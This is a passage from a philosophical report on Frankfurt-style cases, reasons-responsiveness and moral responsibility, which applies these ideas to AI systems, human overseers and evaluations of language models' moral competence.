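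Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, points out that "could have done otherwise" means different things depending on which facts we hold fixed. The car could have driven on if we ignore the safety driver, but not if we count her. Kaiserman thinks a defender cannot save the principle by choosing a sense that leaves out standby interveners, because the intervener can be inside the agent. For example, Ann decides to steal a bag for her own reasons, but if she had decided against it, a dormant kleptomania would have compelled her to steal it anyway. We cannot set her kleptomania aside by ignoring her surroundings. Kaiserman argues that to choose the right facts we must already know what caused the action, which is what Frankfurt thought mattered.

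This is helpful for machines, whose fallback is often another part of the same software. For guidance control, it matters whether the fallback helped to produce the action, not whether it is inside or outside the machine.

### How does the intervener know when to act?

Black needs a way to tell what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always have twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet based an objection, the *dilemma defence*, on this "prior sign". They ask whether the sign guarantees the decision.

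If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, earlier causes have fixed that decision. People who think that determinism rules out responsibility will then deny that Jones is responsible, and we cannot simply assume that he is. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can show the sign that satisfies Black and still decide the other way, so he has a robust alternative. Either way, Jones is not both clearly responsible and clearly without an alternative.

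Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, accepts determinism in the example. Jones raises his left eyebrow before deciding to vote for the Democrat, and would raise his right one before deciding to vote for the Republican. Black sees the left eyebrow rise and does not intervene. Fischer draws the more limited conclusion that *if* Jones is not responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. He leaves open for now whether Jones is responsible.

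*Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* (2012) replies that Fischer has not shown that Jones lacks alternatives. The eyebrow and the laws of nature entail that Jones *will* vote for the Democrat. To conclude that he *cannot* do otherwise, we must add that determinism takes away alternatives, and Fischer wants his argument to work without that assumption. Black's certainty does not help, because knowing what someone will do does not make it unavoidable. This seems a fair criticism of the example, but it does not refute Frankfurt's original thought that Black is irrelevant because he did nothing.

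Other philosophers try to build a case in which nothing determines the decision. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction, and only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Such a reason might occur to him at any moment, and even then he might not act on it. A device in his brain would make him cheat if the reason occurred to him with enough force. The reason never does, and Joe cheats without the device intervening. The device is triggered by something Joe would need to decide otherwise, so it does not have to predict his decision.

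In Alfred Mele and David Robb's version, Black does not need a sign to predict what the man will decide. He starts a process in the man's brain that will produce a certain decision at a set moment unless the man makes that decision on his own at that moment. The man's undetermined deliberation leads him to the decision exactly then, so Black's process does not produce it. Because the man might otherwise have decided differently at that moment, Mele and Robb add that the process has disabled the brain pathways he would have needed to do so.

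Critics have focused on the disabled pathways. If no other decision is physically possible, the man's deliberation may be deterministic after all. Pereboom compares the deliberation to an atom that could swerve at random if it were not falling through a tube that fits it exactly. Carlos Moya objects that the man no longer responds to reasons, because he would decide to steal a car even if he learned that its alarm system would almost certainly kill him.

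Moya's objection matters most for Fischer because it challenges guidance control as well as alternatives. Fischer could answer that the blockage is not part of the man's own mechanism, which would respond to the alarm if it operated alone. This answer is convincing if Black's process is separate from that mechanism, but less convincing if Black has altered the pathways the man reasons with.

An override on a machine can raise the same difficulty. A filter on a model's outputs does not change the model's processing, but the model can still complete a forbidden output before the filter blocks it. Retraining the model so that it cannot produce such outputs removes that alternative, but also changes how it produces permitted ones.

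### A program and its copy

An example invented for this report shows how close a machine can come to Frankfurt's design. A shop uses a program to decide on refunds. An overseer first runs an exact copy of the program on the same request with the same random seed. If the copy refuses a refund that the shop owes, the overseer blocks the original before it starts, and a clerk pays the customer. Otherwise the overseer does nothing. Suppose a customer returns a faulty kettle. The copy grants her refund, and then the original does too.

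The copy's answer is an excellent prior sign of the original's, since a second run with the same seed normally gives the same answer. The sign comes from outside the original's own processing, so the overseer can act before the original shows any inclination to refuse. The original's only alternative to granting the refund is for the overseer to block it before it has done anything, and that alternative is not robust by Fischer's standard.

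The dilemma defence still applies, because the copy is a reliable sign of the original's answer only if the request, program and seed together determine that answer. Someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will say the original was never responsible, with or without an overseer.

We can remove the determinism by giving each run its own random numbers from a physical source of noise. Suppose the program wrongly refuses this kind of request one time in ten.

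| Copy | Original, if allowed to run | Share of requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Grants | 81% | The overseer rightly does nothing |
| Grants | Refuses | 9% | The wrong refusal gets through |
| Refuses | Grants | 9% | The overseer blocks a good decision |
| Refuses | Refuses | 1% | The overseer blocks a bad decision |

The overseer now cuts wrong refusals only from 10 per cent to 9. The original can still refuse a refund after the copy has granted it, so the original has the alternative that the overseer was supposed to remove.

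A compromise is to record one set of numbers from the noise source and give it to both runs. The recorded numbers then fix the answer, even if the distant past did not, and the copy's answer is again a perfect sign of the original's. The example therefore requires only a fixed link between those numbers and the answer, not determinism everywhere. This will not satisfy a libertarian, who wants the decision itself to be open, because the answer is already fixed when the original starts.

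So the example does assume determinism where, according to the dilemma defence, it must, although for a program this is a fact about how it runs and not just a stipulation. The example cannot refute the Principle of Alternative Possibilities for someone who believes that nobody is responsible for a determined decision. It does support the narrower claim that if the original lacks guidance control, the overseer is not the reason. Without the overseer, the original performs the same steps on the same numbers and grants the refund.

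*A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention* uses finite state machines, simple models that move between a fixed set of states according to rules, to argue that Frankfurt's classic examples fail because they rely on an intervener who lacks agency. A short program acting as overseer fits this description, and Frankfurt explicitly allowed a machine to replace Black, his intervener. A human overseer fits it less well because she might hesitate or change her mind. Her presence may therefore make a machine's misconduct unlikely but not impossible.

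### Can a standby human give a machine an ability?

Neil Levy argues that an intervener who never acts can still change what a person is able to do. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* (Cova, 2014) discusses Levy's example of Jillian, who sees a child drowning. She swims well, but her phobia of deep water is so strong that she would panic and fail to reach the child. She does not know how strong the phobia is, or that a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and will calm her fear if she decides to attempt the rescue. She does not try, and the child drowns.

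Jillian seems responsible for the death, because she would have saved the child if she had tried. Without the surgeon, she would be to blame only for not trying. Levy concludes that the surgeon's presence gives her the ability to save the child. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, he argues that there is no principled reason to count standby interveners when they enable someone and ignore them in ordinary Frankfurt cases. If the surgeon can add an ability that responsibility depends on, Black may take one away. We then can't simply assume that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black.

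Enabling cases also create difficulties for the view that Jones keeps the ability to do otherwise while Black stands ready to intervene. Cohen argues in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* that Kadri Vihvelin's version of this view is incompatible with cases in which a standby intervener gives someone an ability.

Cova replies that Jillian may gain a *possibility*, not an ability. If she carried a potion that suppressed her phobia, she would not yet be able to save the child, but saving the child would be open to her. With the surgeon present, this possibility means that by not trying she also fails to save the child. Voting is different, because what Jones does when he votes normally depends on what actually happens and not on what else was open to him. Black can therefore remove possibilities without changing the nature of the vote.

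Cova also argues that Frankfurt's conclusion does not need the comparison that Levy attacks, because we can judge that Jones is responsible without first imagining the case without Black. Cova gave 200 people a story, written by Miller and Feltz, about a security guard who decides to steal a car. A device in his brain would have made him decide to steal it if he had not done so himself. Of the 179 who agreed that the guard could not have done otherwise, 163 (91 per cent) held him responsible. Among the 97 who said they had not compared the story with one without the device, 86 still held him responsible.

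The survey shows that the judgement is common and does not depend on the comparison, but it does not show that the judgement is correct. According to Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, Levy suspects that people are inconsistent because they accept that an idle intervener can add relevant capacities but not that he can remove them. Cova answers with a reversed example. Jillian has no phobia and no wish to help, but if she had tried to help, an evil neuroscientist would have given her a paralysing fear of water. People should judge that she is to blame for not trying but not for the death. If they do, they can recognise that an idle intervener removes capacities as well as adds them.

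Suppose a hospital robot cannot open heavy fire doors, but a remote operator is watching and would open one if the robot approached it. A patient beyond the door needs medicine, and the robot stays where it is. On Levy's view, the operator gives the robot an ability to deliver the medicine, while on Cova's, she makes delivery possible. On either view, if robots can be responsible at all, this one is responsible for failing to deliver the medicine, not merely for failing to try.

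This does not extend to reasons-responsiveness. Suppose the robot cannot recognise any moral reason, and the operator would correct it whenever a patient's need called for a different action. Cova holds that Jillian already responds to reasons in everyday life, and that the surgeon only stops her phobia from interfering. The robot has no such capacity for the operator to protect. On Fischer's account, the operator's correction would also be a different mechanism from the one that produces the robot's behaviour, so while she stays idle she contributes nothing to that mechanism's responsiveness.

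Cova allows that an intervener who never steps in might sometimes change the nature of an action. If killing in self-defence means killing when there was no gentler way to save oneself, a hidden protector could turn what would otherwise be self-defence into a plain killing. Similarly, if a delivery drone crashes into a parked car to avoid a child, the damage looks necessary, but less so if an operator would otherwise have stopped the drone safely. The drone's guidance control would be the same in both cases, but its action would be harder to justify in the second.

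### The overseer who does nothing

The overseer may also be responsible, for failing to override the machine. Responsibility for failing to act seems to follow different rules from responsibility for acting. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from van Inwagen, Bob sees a man being robbed and beaten and decides not to bother calling the police. He does not know that every phone in the city is out of order. Bob may be responsible for not *trying* to call, but he does not seem responsible for not calling, because he could not have called.

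In 1991 Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility for an omission requires the freedom to perform the omitted action, even though responsibility for an action does not require the freedom to refrain. Fischer had earlier suggested as a reason that when a person does nothing, there is nothing for guidance control to guide, so she can have only regulative control.

Fischer and Ravizza later withdrew the claim, and one of the Encyclopedia's examples suggests why someone might. Luke, a lazy lifeguard, does not even consider saving a drowning swimmer. If he had, an overwhelming fear he doesn't know he has would have paralysed him, so he could not have saved the swimmer or even decided to try. But the fear is never triggered, and his indifference fully explains why he does nothing, so he seems responsible.

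Suppose a safety driver sees that her car is heading for a cyclist but cannot be bothered to brake. If the brake works and she could have used it, she had regulative control and is responsible on any of these views. If the brake cable has snapped without her knowledge, she is like Bob, to blame for not trying but perhaps not for the collision. If the brake works but she would have frozen in panic at the thought of using it, she is like Luke.

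A driver who is asleep cannot brake either, but she may be responsible because of something she did earlier. Philosophers call this *tracing*. A man who becomes violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from throwing a punch, but we still blame him because he chose to drink. We can also blame a driver who chose to stay up all night before her shift. The case for blaming her is weaker if she could not have known that her earlier choice would leave her unfit to drive, for example if she took a new medicine that carried no warning about drowsiness.

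Someone who must approve each of a machine's actions is in a different position from someone who can only interrupt it, because approving is itself an action. On Fischer's account, she needs only guidance control over her approval to be responsible for it, so she cannot excuse herself by pointing out that a colleague would have approved the same thing.

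## How responsive to reasons must an agent be?

Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to be "moderately" responsive to reasons, a standard they settled on after rejecting a stricter one and a laxer one. To apply any of the three, we identify the mechanism that produced a person's action, then imagine other situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates but she has a *sufficient reason* to do otherwise, meaning a reason good enough to settle that she should. In each situation, we ask whether she would recognise the reason and whether she would act on it. The standards differ in how often the answer has to be yes.

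### Too strict and too lax

*Strong* reasons-responsiveness requires that whenever the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise, she recognises it and acts on it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this is too demanding. Matilda is enjoying a dance when she hears that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her. She thinks she really ought to go, but she keeps waltzing. Her mechanism is not strongly responsive, because she ignored a sufficient reason to stop. The same is true of anyone who knowingly does wrong. A theory that required strong responsiveness would therefore excuse all the people we most readily blame.

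*Weak* reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. Suppose Matilda, who needs money, would stop waltzing for $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum. She is weakly reasons-responsive because one offer would stop her, but something is clearly wrong with how she decides.

### The moderate standard

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the moderate standard clause by clause. It has two parts:

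1. *Regular receptivity.* There is a range of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she recognises it. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral.
2. *Weak reactivity.* In at least one such situation, the agent also chooses and acts differently because of the reason. This reason need not be a moral one.

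Suppose you buy a $50 ticket to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. You would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Todd and Tognazzini think that unless you could make sense of this difference, you are not responsible even for buying the ticket at $50.

Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing the person afterwards to find out which reasons she would accept as sufficient. A sane interviewer must be able to follow the pattern in her answers, and the pattern must have some basis in reality. A man who rejects every ticket with an even number because he believes even numbers are poisonous is consistent, but he would fail the second requirement. Fischer and Ravizza accept that everyone makes some mistakes, and they leave the required degree of regularity to judgement.

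### Why one reaction is enough

The standard requires so little reactivity because Fischer and Ravizza believe that reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason, they argue, it can react to any. They do not believe this about receptivity. Someone may see that a price is too high but be unable to see that a joke is cruel, so recognizing one reason is little evidence that a person can recognize others.

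Fischer and Ravizza need the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, to make their theory work under determinism. If determinism is true, Matilda would ignore her mother's accident in every exact replay of her evening, so no replay could show that her mechanism was able to react to that reason. But if she would have stopped for $1,000, and their claim is right, her mechanism could have reacted to the accident too. In *Replies*, Fischer (2010) calls this capacity to respond differently to the actual reason an important part of the theory.

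Fischer and Ravizza discuss an apparent counterexample involving addiction in their 1998 book. Brown is addicted to Plezu, a highly pleasurable drug, and only a strong reason would get him to do without it. His mechanism seems to react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones. Fischer and Ravizza answer that a strong reason would give Brown much more energy or focus, and that he would then be acting from a different mechanism. His reaction would not be evidence about the mechanism he normally acts from.

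According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna sees no basis for this answer. It is simpler to say that Brown has one mechanism, which reacts only to reasons of a certain strength. McKenna and Paul Russell also find it ironic that we would blame Matilda for ignoring her mother when the theory's evidence that she could have reacted is that she would have stopped for money.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that imaginary situations can reveal a real capacity, as when we call a glass fragile because it would break if dropped. But a stuck door that opens to a hard shove may not open to a gentle push. They still have to explain why an agent that would react to a strong reason can also react to weaker ones.

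### The man who stayed at home

Alfred Mele describes a man, Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house for ten years, whatever his family has said or offered. He has just missed his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of fire, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have gone out and attended the wedding. One possible situation in which he would go is enough for weak reactivity, so Fred seems to meet the moderate standard. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, because he is not to blame for his phobia and only something as frightening as a fire could overcome it.

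Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but would not call him blameworthy. He is a suitable target for resentment, but it does not follow that anyone should, all things considered, resent him. They contrast Fred, whose fear is strong but not irresistible, with people who lack control because they have an irresistible urge or because someone else is manipulating their brain. They add that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help us work out how much blame is appropriate.

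The difference between Fred and a manipulated man is real, but this reply fits badly with what Fischer and Ravizza say about Brown. If a strong reason would give Brown so much extra energy that he acted from a different mechanism, the terror of a fire would surely do the same for Fred. Fred's reaction to the fire would then be no evidence about the mechanism that kept him at home, and no grounds for calling him responsible.

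Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, concedes more. He says he could accept Mele's suggestion of a tougher reactivity condition, one that Fred would not meet, without losing the main features of his theory. The condition might use "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction in the outer spheres would not necessarily be enough for responsibility, though he admits that the borders would be hard to draw. Todd and Tognazzini cite the same article for his view that the theory could survive without the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, but Fischer does not drop the claim in his answer to Mele. He explains in a footnote that an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so on a particular occasion.

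### Blind spots

Todd and Tognazzini give their own counterexample about receptivity. Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes holds back because of it, but he cannot see *your* pain as a reason. His mechanism seems to pass the moderate standard, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

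Fischer and Ravizza might answer that such an odd pattern is not understandable. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that her pain matters. The same problem would arise with a less odd blind spot, such as if Tony could recognise every type of reason except pain, and pain was the only reason not to slap you.

Todd and Tognazzini therefore propose adding that the mechanism must be able to recognise the actual reason against the action. This would excuse Tony for slapping you but not for slapping Jessica. The change seems right, and it is small enough to leave the rest of the theory as it was.

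### Three systems and a hundred requests

A test makes the differences between the standards easier to see. Suppose we give a system 100 requests, each with a sufficient moral reason to refuse, and count how many of those reasons it recognises and how many it acts on by refusing. We assume for now that we can tell what it recognises and that the same mechanism handles every request, although both are hard to establish for a real trained system.

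To pass the strong standard, the system must recognise and act on all 100 reasons. To pass the weak standard, it must act on at least one. To pass the moderate standard, it must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and act on at least one.

Consider three invented systems. A *reliable* system recognises 95 of the reasons and acts on 90. A *pliable* system also recognises 95 but acts on only 2. An *erratic* system recognises 50, with no pattern, and acts on all 50. The last column of the table shows a stricter version of the moderate standard, which requires a system to act on at least half of the reasons it recognises.

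| System | Recognises | Acts on | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Tougher moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95 | 90 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Pliable | 95 | 2 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Erratic | 50 | 50 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The moderate standard tests for control rather than good conduct. Only the pliable system passes it, although the erratic system refuses 25 times as many bad requests and anyone worried about harm would prefer to use it. The pliable system grants 93 requests after recognising a sufficient reason to refuse, which would be grounds for blame in a person. The erratic system might recognise that 20 pills are a dangerous dose but not that 30 are, much like the concertgoer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million.

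The erratic system fails because its answers have no pattern, not because it recognises only 50 reasons. If it recognised the reason in all 50 requests written in English and in none of the 50 written in Welsh, anyone could understand the pattern, and the system could pass with the same score. Under Todd and Tognazzini's extra clause, it would still not be responsible for granting the Welsh requests. The clause would also excuse the reliable system for the 5 reasons it missed, if it was unable to recognise them, but not for the 5 it recognised and ignored.

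The pliable system's two refusals are weak evidence, because a refusal counts as a reaction only if the reason led to it. A system that refused 2 per cent of all requests at random would have an 87 per cent chance of refusing at least one of the 100 requests. To check for this, we could give the system 100 matching requests without the moral reason and see whether it still refuses some.

A system that refuses nothing in the test's hundred situations might still be weakly reactive, since weak reactivity requires a reaction in only one *possible* situation. Fred, for example, would turn down a hundred invitations but still run from a fire. The test is also stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's standard, which allows the one reaction to be to a non-moral reason. A system that recognised 95 moral reasons and acted on none could meet their standard if it would refuse a request because the work cost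 too much.

### What a graded standard would change

*Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza do. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* discusses a framework by Coates and Swenson in which responsiveness comes in degrees rather than being pass or fail. On a graded standard, the reliable system in the test, which acts on 95 per cent of the reasons it recognises, could count as having far more control than the pliable one, which acts on 2 per cent.

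Percentages can mislead, though. Imagine an official who is offered 95 bribes and sees each time that he should refuse, but takes 93 of them. He also acts on 2 per cent of the reasons he recognises. If a low score meant little control, he would be partly excused because he took so many bribes. The strong standard has the same fault, since it excuses everyone who knowingly does wrong.

It would help to know which two requests the pliable system refused. If carrying out either one would have killed thousands of people, the system is like Fred, and only an extreme reason moves it. If the requests were minor, weak reasons can move it too, and it is more like the official. Fischer's spheres seem to capture this difference better than a percentage does, provided they measure how strong a reason has to be before the agent reacts.

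### A thermostat and a loan program

Some formal work on responsibility in AI does not test for control. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) lists three conditions for responsibility for an outcome: the agent had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers works out the last two in detail using causal models but assumes the first is met, treating any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under the system's control.

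This lets him concentrate on causation and belief, but it also means that the reliable, pliable and erratic systems all have control over everything they do, as long as they run without faults. Fischer and Ravizza's standard distinguishes between the three systems, and it can also be applied to much simpler machines.

A thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20°C. Suppose that on 100 cold days there is a sufficient moral reason to leave the heating off, such as a faulty boiler that would fill a child's bedroom with fumes. The thermostat turns it on every time, because temperature is its only input. It neither recognises nor acts on any of these reasons, so it fails both the strong and moderate standards.

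A thermostat might still pass the weak standard outside this test, because that standard does not require moral reasons. A room temperature of 25°C is a good reason to turn the heating off. If the thermostat acts for that reason when it turns the heating off, it is weakly reasons-responsive. A more natural view is that it does not act for reasons, since it cannot take the warmth of the room as counting for or against anything.

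The bank's loan software, which refuses every loan above four times the applicant's income, is a harder case. Suppose it receives 100 applications that the bank ought to refuse because the debt would ruin the borrower. Seventy are above the limit, so the program refuses those and grants the other 30. The pattern is easy to understand, and it has a basis in reality, because very large loans often ruin people. If each refusal counts as recognising a moral reason and acting on it, the program passes the moderate standard.

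We can check whether the loan program should count as responsive to reasons by varying the reason to refuse separately from the size of the loan relative to income. A woman applies for a loan of three times her income and mentions that she is about to lose her job. This is a strong reason to refuse, but the program grants the loan. The program then refuses a retired man with a small income and large savings who asks for five times his income, even though the reason to refuse is gone because he could repay the loan tomorrow.

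The program bases its decisions on the ratio of loan to income, not on the danger to the borrower. The programmer recognised that danger and chose a limit on the ratio that usually indicates it. On this evidence, the program itself recognises no moral reasons, so it does not meet the requirement that an agent recognise at least some.

But people also follow rough rules. A programmer could correct both mistakes by adding rules about jobs and savings, and with enough rules the program might sort applications as well as a conscientious loan officer. Whether it would then recognise moral reasons depends on whether recognition involves anything more than sorting cases correctly.

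## Can a trained system recognise moral reasons?

Being a machine doesn't seem to prevent a system from detecting the facts that give people moral reasons. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) defend this view in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* with the example of someone who is drowning. A system can be responsible for ignoring her only if it can detect that she needs help. They argue that it could do so without a detector for anything as abstract as need, which humans don't have either. We can tell that someone needs help by her yelling and waving her arms, just as we see an apple by its colours and shading. A machine with a camera and a microphone can pick up the same signs.

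On their account, detecting a fact requires only an internal state that correlates with it. If *S* is the fact that someone is drowning and *R* is a state of the system, the condition is

P(*S* | *R*) ≠ P(*S*)

The probability that someone is drowning changes once we know that the system is in state *R*. Suppose the chance that someone is drowning off a certain beach in any given minute is 1 in 10,000, but 1 in 5 when a camera system is in its alarm state. By this standard, the alarm state detects drowning, even though it is wrong four times out of five.

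This condition is very easy to meet. A thermometer meets it, because more people swim on hot days, so a reading of 30°C raises the probability that someone is drowning. The bank's loan program also meets it, because a high loan-to-income ratio correlates with financial ruin.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that a state must do more than correlate with a fact to represent it, and that recognising a moral fact may also require awareness of it as a reason to act. They argue that this awareness consists in having the information available for reasoning and guiding action, and that a machine can have it. To represent an action as right or wrong, a system needs only a function from actions and circumstances to moral verdicts, which it can adjust through feedback.

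Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes what recognising a reason adds to detecting a fact. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer path and injure nobody. Aleks is sensitive to moral considerations if he picks out the injury as morally relevant. He recognises a moral reason only if he also counts the injury against taking the short path.

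Semler argues that neither step requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the agent. Someone can know that pain matters, and know its signs, without feeling anything when she notices it. Semler does require moral concepts, and having them takes more than using moral words correctly in simple cases. The agent should at least be able to tell moral rules from conventions and combine its concepts freely. For example, if it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Semler does not claim that any existing AI system has such concepts.

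### Proxies

A trained system may track something that usually accompanies a moral reason rather than the reason itself. For example, a model might learn to object to any message containing the word "steal", whatever the message is about. Jin and colleagues (2022) gave language models cases in which it might be right to break a rule. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the MINT research lab at the Australian National University, the models relied heavily on literal rules and on associations with single words, with a correlation of 0.90 for certain keywords.

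But people use proxies too, since yelling and waving are only signs that a swimmer needs help. The difference is that a competent lifeguard can correct for them when they mislead. She ignores a swimmer who is waving to a friend and goes to help one who is silent and barely moving.

We can therefore test for proxies as we tested the loan program, by using cases that contain either the reason or its usual sign, but not both. Unlike that program, a language model takes in the whole request, so it has at least the information it would need to pass. If it followed the reason in all such cases, a critic would have to name some other proxy that varied exactly as the reason did, and the objection would be much weaker.

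### Borrowed verdicts

A system might also give the right verdicts because it copies people who saw the reasons. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" with a vast database of human moral decisions and their circumstances. In a new situation, the machine searches for a past one that matches it in every relevant respect and does what the human did. If it had to negotiate with a hostage taker, it would copy a negotiator who once faced a similar man in a similar building.

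Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds adequately to moral reasons. The facts of a situation determine which moral reasons apply, the human responded to those reasons, and the machine takes the same action in response to the same facts. However, the machine treats the human's action as conclusive evidence of what is right, which philosophers call *moral deference*.

In Alison Hills's example of deference, Eleanor enjoys meat, but a trustworthy friend tells her that eating it is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought. Many philosophers find this troubling, though they do not object to taking a friend's word on ordinary facts. Hills thinks the trouble is that Eleanor does not understand the reasons, so she might fail to conclude that eating chicken is wrong. Others think deference undermines Eleanor's autonomy because her new belief does not express her own character.

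Gudmunsen concludes from the point about autonomy that the machine is not responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen suggests that the same may be true of systems that learn from human feedback, and perhaps of language models, which are a borderline case. The argument is about whether the machine's way of deciding is its own. It does not show that the machine fails to recognise reasons, and Gudmunsen thinks the machine has moral understanding.

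It seems too generous to say that the machine recognises moral reasons. It looks for a past situation that matches in every *relevant* respect, and someone has to decide which respects are relevant. Gudmunsen suggests calibrating the search until most people agree that it takes account of the differences that matter. In that case, the people who calibrate it recognise the moral reasons, and the machine only looks up the result.

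Training gives a language model weights rather than a file of past decisions to search, and users often describe situations that nobody has judged before. To handle these well, the model has to extend what it learned to new cases, as a person would if she worked out for herself that eating chicken is wrong. Children also get many of their first moral beliefs from adults, as even critics of moral deference accept. Learning from other people's verdicts therefore doesn't prevent a system from recognising moral reasons later, but we need experiments to find out whether language models recognise them.

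### Words without the world

A model that learned the word "pain" from text has never felt pain, so it may use the word without understanding what it means. Semler replies that there is a third-person concept of pain, which we use to think about other people's pain. Someone with this concept knows that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. They may lack only the knowledge of how pain feels, much as a blind person can have the concept of red without having seen it.

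This is a good argument that grasping pain doesn't require feeling it. It is less helpful against the worry that the model has no contact with people in pain, since a blind person lives among red things and can ask about them. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller offer a better reply, based on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation. On this theory, an internal state represents something in the world if it correlates with that thing and the system uses the correlation to perform a task that evolution or learning has shaped it for.

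On Shea's theory, what a model's states are about depends partly on its training. A model may develop states that represent need if developers reward it when the people it advises actually get help. If they reward it only for sentences that sound caring, its states may represent just a style of writing.

In *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff argues that AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life", and that they lack the uncodified skill of "seeing" what is morally relevant in a situation. He concludes that we cannot trust them to behave well across a wide range of situations, though they may do so in limited domains. Cosmos Institute's essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), however, suggests that the best models by all appearances have this skill, and that they probably reason about morality better than the median human.

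### What the tests measure

A model can give a morally good answer for bad reasons or for none. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes moral *performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Tests of performance are vulnerable to what Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call the facsimile problem. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the problem is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

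*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. Moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests as well as confirmatory ones.

Most published tests measure performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. In all but one, the models had to give verdicts, and 52 scored the models against a reference such as the answers of paid volunteers. Only 23 examined whether models could pick out or weigh the morally relevant features of a case. Snoswell and colleagues object to scoring against a reference because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems,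 so there is often no correct verdict to match. They also found that nearly every paper used short, tidy cases whose author had already selected the relevant facts, which they consider 99 per cent of the work.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens without that help. They scored answers on five abilities:

- identifying the relevant features
- weighing them
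- connecting them to moral reasons
- reaching a coherent judgement
- noticing when information is missing

MINT reports that on standard cases, language models generally did better than people without expertise, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of the five abilities. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. On these cases, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features fell sharply.

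These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are better. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reanalysed the MoReBench benchmark, for which philosophers had written a checklist of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models had scored poorly when they wrote free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing a checklist, and used another language model to judge how many of the philosophers' points each checklist included. The table gives some of their results for 100 dilemmas, with points weighted by importance.

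| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's checklist | Score for its free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

A free-form answer that leaves out a consideration is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot recognise it. In a further comparison, Zhu and Lazar found that points only the models listed outnumbered points only the philosophers listed by more than two to one.

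The checklist scores barely distinguish the newest models from Mistral 7B, a small and much older model that did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are good at identifying what matters morally, or a model can score well by listing many standard considerations. Asking for a checklist also prompts the model to look for moral considerations, an instruction that is usually absent when a person needs help.

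### Irrelevant wording

If a system recognises moral reasons, changes unrelated to those reasons should make little difference to its judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors", half very short stories and half pictures. The stories described things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed the stories before moral questions and measured how much the probabilities of the models' answers changed.

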